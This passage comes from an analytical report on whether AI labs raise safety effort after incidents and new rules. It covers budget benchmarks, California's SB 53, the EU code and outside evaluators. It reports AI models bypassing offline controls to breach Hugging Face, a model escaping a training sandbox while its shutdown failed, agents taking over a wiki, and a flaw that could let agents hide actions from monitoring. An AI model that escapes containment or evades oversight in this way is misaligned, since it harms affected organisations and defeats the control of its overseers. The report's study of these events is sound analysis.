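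The small number of posts adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic published 86 over five years, or about 17 a year. If each post had an even chance of concerning safety, the share in a single year would often be 10 points above or below 50% by luck, and sometimes 20. Estimating a trend across several years reduces this problem, but the study's ranges for the three companies still overlapped or nearly did.

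The study also counts a short blog post the same as a paper that took a large team a year. The author suggests counting only research papers and weighting them by the number of people who wrote them. This would measure published effort better but would still leave out unpublished work. The simpler count does have one use, because it tracks published safety research, which is the part other labs can copy.

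### Safety spending and the one-third benchmark

Labs' financial accounts are not designed to show a single figure for safety spending on staff and compute. American accounting rules require companies to report research and development spending, but not to divide it by purpose. The compute figures that Gan took from Anthropic's prospectus combine safety research with capabilities research, free users and internal use, so an investor can't work out a safety budget from them.

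Outside estimates don't show safety spending separately either. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, and safety work is spread across all four. For Anthropic, Epoch AI can't separate staff from other costs.

When companies announce safety spending, the money often goes to outsiders. For example, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, launched a $10 million programme of research grants in December 2023. We can't tell from the size of such grants how much a lab spends on its own safety research.

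In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They based this benchmark on a judgement about priorities, not on a calculation like Gordon and Loeb's.

The benchmark applies to money, so it shouldn't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6% of compute or Olson's 3.4% of staff. The next table divides a research budget into compute and everything else, which is mostly staff. For a given safety share of compute, it shows how much of the other spending would have to go to safety to bring safety's share of the whole budget to a third.

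| Compute's share of the research budget | If 6% of compute is for safety | If 15% of compute is for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 41% |
| 50% | 61% | 52% |
| 70% | 97% | 76% |
| 80% | Impossible | Impossible |

If a lab devotes 6% of its compute to safety and compute takes more than about 71% of its research budget, less than a third of that budget goes to safety, even if every researcher works on it. Counting mixed work might raise the safety share of compute to 15%, but that would raise the 71% limit only to about 78%. Compute is usually the largest research cost at a frontier lab, so Anthropic was probably well below the one-third benchmark in the week it measured. To exceed it, the company would have needed either an unusually small compute bill and a research staff who mostly worked on safety, or a much broader definition of safety work than the one it used.

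A lab could also reach the one-third benchmark by reclassifying instruction training as safety work, or by running expensive tests that were unlikely to find anything new. The benchmark would be more useful if labs published their budgets using a common definition of safety work and described what the money paid for.

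## Whether AI labs spend more after incidents and new rules

No lab publishes its safety budget, but labs' announcements can give some idea of whether their safety effort changes after something goes wrong. To attribute a change to an incident or a law, a researcher would want to know the date of the incident or law, measure safety effort the same way before and after it, and compare the lab with a similar one that it didn't affect.

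A before-and-after comparison can mislead even when the dates are clear. Suppose a lab decides in May to put 20 more people on monitoring from September. In July its models break into another company's computers, and in August it announces 25 new monitoring jobs. All 25 would seem to result from the breach, although the lab had already planned 20 of them. The kind of effort also matters, because a lab can write a longer safety policy without giving anyone more time or chips to carry it out.

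### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. One of OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related fault in early July didn't grasp the importance of those signs.

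| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models took part in the breach |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may have "Critical" hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause, a hold on its largest planned run and wider monitoring |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 20 September | Another research model escapes a restricted training environment |
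| Late September | OpenAI announces a second, broader pause |
| 1 October | Training resumes |

OpenAI took its first measures before it had the worrying results for Astra. Immediately after the breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August.

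OpenAI announced a hold on its largest run and lifted it ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted once the new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it didn't prevent the release of the existing version. *Safety overview* (2026) announced that release 27 days after the first public warning. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had never published a release date, so outsiders can't measure the delay.

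The new monitoring is the best evidence of a lasting increase in safety compute. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes an earlier system that reviewed the full record of each session by OpenAI's internal coding agents. Before the breach, OpenAI also monitored many of its frontier training runs, but not the tests that led to the breach. The new system covers such tests, and OpenAI estimates that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

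The increase in safety compute is probably smaller than the 20% overhead, because some of the monitoring isn't new. For example, if a lab's tool-using work takes 100 units of compute, and the lab used to use 6 units to monitor part of that work but now uses 20 to monitor all of it, its safety compute has risen by 14 units. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used for monitoring before.

OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The Deep View, summarising Heath's interview with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that significant compute and a significant number of researchers went to alignment research and monitoring. Altman gave no figures, and OpenAI hasn't said how long the researchers will stay. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows engineers returned to their normal work after about two months.

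### The second pause

On 20 September another OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

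In July, OpenAI's security alert came eight days after the models first got into Hugging Face's servers. The two incidents differ in many ways, but detection seems to have improved a great deal, while oversight improved less. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, staff should stop a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

The September pause covered more than the August one. OpenAI stopped training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, and decided to start a new training run rather than continue with the model that had escaped. It therefore lost the benefit of at least some of the compute it had used on that model. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, which was only 11 days after the escape.

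OpenAI used the pause to build training environments with no internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this testing "high-compute" but gives no compute figure in its summary. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. In November, OpenAI announced another round of security work with an outside company, Cathedral, so at least some of the extra effort continued after training resumed.

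OpenAI also searched its records for other incidents and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Outsiders found some of this activity first, including about 17,000 posts that the agents had left on a nearly abandoned German wiki, which researchers reported in early September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says the company admitted the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode, and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. By the end of the month, OpenAI was publishing individual incident reports. The timing suggests that publicity increased disclosure, much as it seems to increase hiring after data breaches.

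### Anthropic as a comparison

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's position was that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. Both companies were preparing to go public, so each had reason to fear a delayed model release as well as another breach.

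Anthropic is a poor comparison group for OpenAI because it had incidents of its own. Its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Meta reported similar problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Subtracting Anthropic's change in effort from OpenAI's would therefore tend to understate the effect of the incidents, as with the spillovers described earlier.

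The companies may have responded differently because they had different problems. A mistaken internet connection is easier to fix than an environment that models have repeatedly broken out of. But Anthropic had also become less confident about its own risks. According to a cybersecurity blog's reading of the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for one kind of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that one of its chemical and biological safeguards had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. That weakens the argument that existing safeguards made a pause unnecessary, which depends on those safeguards working as described.

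### Was it the breach, or a more capable model?

According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had made the work more urgent. Altman also said that no single incident led to the slowdown. He pointed to powerful models that were advancing faster than expected and showing "various degrees of misalignment".

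It is hard to tell whether OpenAI added safety measures because of the breach or because its models had become more capable, since a weaker model probably couldn't have broken in. The dates suggest a cause for some measures. OpenAI restricted tool use in its research clusters before it announced the Astra results, so the breach is the likely cause. After announcing them, it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, so capability is the likelier cause. The two-week pause probably had both causes.

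OpenAI's safety framework also seems to have mattered. Fortune reports that it committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical threshold, so continuing as before would have meant breaking a published promise. That promise had limits, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already revising the framework on the day it announced the pause.

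Some of the safety work was under way before the summer. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects. In tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI announced this improvement six weeks after disclosing the breach, but the breach should not get credit for all of it.

Staff may have pushed for the pause too. Axios lists several senior safety or ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI. It also quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, who argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. More than 1,300 lab employees signed a statement calling for slower development, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. If researchers are hard to replace, their departure is a private loss to the lab even without a lawsuit or fine.

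Labs also faced the threat of new laws. According to Rep. Lieu's office, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the breach. A lab might slow down partly to persuade Congress that such a law is unnecessary.

The breach is still the most plausible reason OpenAI expanded its monitoring of internal tests. The company already had the technology but had not applied it to the evaluations that went wrong, and it required monitoring for such evaluations within weeks. The evidence that its total safety spending rose is much weaker, because the transferred researchers and compute may have come from other safety projects as well as from capability work.

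### ChatGPT after the suicide lawsuits

A year before the pause, OpenAI had to respond to a different kind of harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The company then made several changes:

- On the day of the lawsuit, it admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and said it would introduce parental controls.
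- On 29 September, it launched the controls. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the company detected signs of acute distress.
- On 27 October, it reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.
- In January 2026, it began using an age-prediction system to apply teenage protections to accounts that probably belonged to minors.

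OpenAI released the parental controls 34 days after the lawsuit. It may have started some of this work earlier, since it had introduced reminders to take breaks on 4 August. It also said it had planned to publish more after its next major update but was doing so sooner because of recent cases. The lawsuit therefore probably affected when OpenAI announced the work and may have affected the work itself.

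Other chatbot companies changed their products during the same months. In October Character.AI, which faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers, said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Meta announced new controls for parents. But neither company shows what a firm would have done without outside pressure. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had ordered seven companies, including all three, to explain how they protected children. California then passed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users.

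OpenAI's response was strongest for minors, the group involved in the first lawsuit. In October 2025 Altman said the company would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions for adults because it now had better tools for dealing with serious mental health problems. Seven more lawsuits were filed in November, most of them about adults. Better answers in sensitive conversations might have helped those adults, but parental controls could not have.

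For these changes, OpenAI built new features, retrained its models and needed people to review serious alerts. Building parental controls is mostly a fixed cost, while the cost of reviewing alerts grows with use. The lawsuits are good evidence that the product changed but only indirect evidence that spending rose, because OpenAI hasn't published either cost.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

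The largest labs had safety frameworks before SB 53 became law. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024 and Meta in early 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic added a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and said that the law formalised practices it already followed. Anthropic must follow the new framework, but this doesn't show that it tested its models more thoroughly.

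A lab that must follow its framework has a reason to word its promises cautiously. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework and said it had complied. Whoever was right, a lab's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a vaguer framework would have avoided the dispute.

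Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy that same month, but this isn't good evidence that California's SB 53 caused the change, because the employee who led the revision gave other reasons and Anthropic keeps the policy separate from its framework for that law.

In the earlier example, a two-week delay cost a lab about $100 million, a hundred times the law's maximum fine for one violation. The law probably influences labs more through the public promises it creates, as the signed reports do, than through its fines.

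### The EU code and a moving deadline

Companies can choose to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with duties in the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who follow the code's safety chapter must assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect their models from theft, and report serious incidents. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate each of these models, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators.

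OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act applies to Meta anyway, so a gap between Meta and the others would measure the effect of signing rather than the effect of the law.

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't impose fines until August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, that is $900 million, so a serious violation could bring a far larger fine than under California's law.

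The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that labs had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The labs may have been preparing for enforcement, as some software makers did before the Cyber Resilience Act. But their models were also becoming more dangerous, which would have given the labs more to write about. Several labs had also weakened their promises to pause, so a fuller framework didn't always commit a lab to doing more.

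The outside evaluations could require additional effort, because a lab has to give evaluators time, access and technical help. Labs used outside testers before the code, though, and they don't publish what they pay for this work or how many staff support it. A researcher could compare how many weeks evaluators had with each model before and after August 2025, but labs rarely disclose that either.

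In July 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Some of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment took effect. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028.

The postponement benefited companies that had waited to comply. If compliance costs a company $10 million, delaying it for 16 months saves about $1.2 million at an interest rate of 10%. A company that had prepared on time missed that saving and may wait longer before the next deadline. The postponement is weak evidence about frontier labs' testing, because it mainly concerns companies that build or use AI for particular high-risk purposes. But it does show why a law's planned start date can be a poor point from which to measure companies' response.

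### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement to give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order said it didn't create a licensing requirement, but that same month the government showed that it could stop a release without such a requirement.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the government restricted it days later. The Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the result works like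 a licensing system.

This gives the government something like the FDA's power to withhold approval from a drug. If a new model brings in an extra $200 million a month in gross profit, as in the earlier example, losing it for 19 days costs about $125 million. A lab would spend a lot on testing to avoid that loss if it knew which tests would satisfy the government.

Labs may not know what would lead officials to restrict a model. Axios noted in August that the details of the voluntary review process were not public, and in November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. If a lab can't predict why officials would restrict its models, it may gain more from spending on lobbying or giving officials early access than from running more safety tests.

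The clearest change after June is in how labs release their models. OpenAI told the administration in August that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official described this as voluntary. Consulting the government takes time and some staff, but OpenAI's decision also followed the breach and the Astra results, so it can't be attributed to the June measures alone.

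| Rule | Visible change at the labs | Published evidence on staff or compute |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | New compliance documents and reports | None that isolates the law's effect |
| EU code of practice | Fuller safety frameworks | None that isolates the code's effect |
| June order and export directive | Withdrawn, limited or delayed releases | None, although release times changed |

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

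In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders much closer access to their work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

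The labs acted after several weeks of public criticism from their own staff. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the three safety researchers, one of whom said the dispute concerned communication with METR. About five weeks later, OpenAI made METR one of its embedded evaluators. This sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI wanted to repair its reputation.

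Other evidence suggests that the labs had been moving in this direction anyway. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already had a section on external review in February. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach and published their own report in August.

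Rules and agreements between companies added to the pressure. The EU code already called for outside evaluation, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September called for an outside auditor. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that month that AI companies were discussing whether to audit each other. Criticism from staff may therefore have affected the timing and depth of the access more than the decision to allow it.

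The evaluators increase oversight without requiring many staff from Anthropic, since there are only six of them and they work for METR. Anthropic still has to answer their questions, give them compute and accept the risk that secrets leak. The biggest drawback for the company may be embarrassment, because an evaluator can contradict it in public.

In November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish that criticism, but it also said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

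METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to BNN Bloomberg. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.
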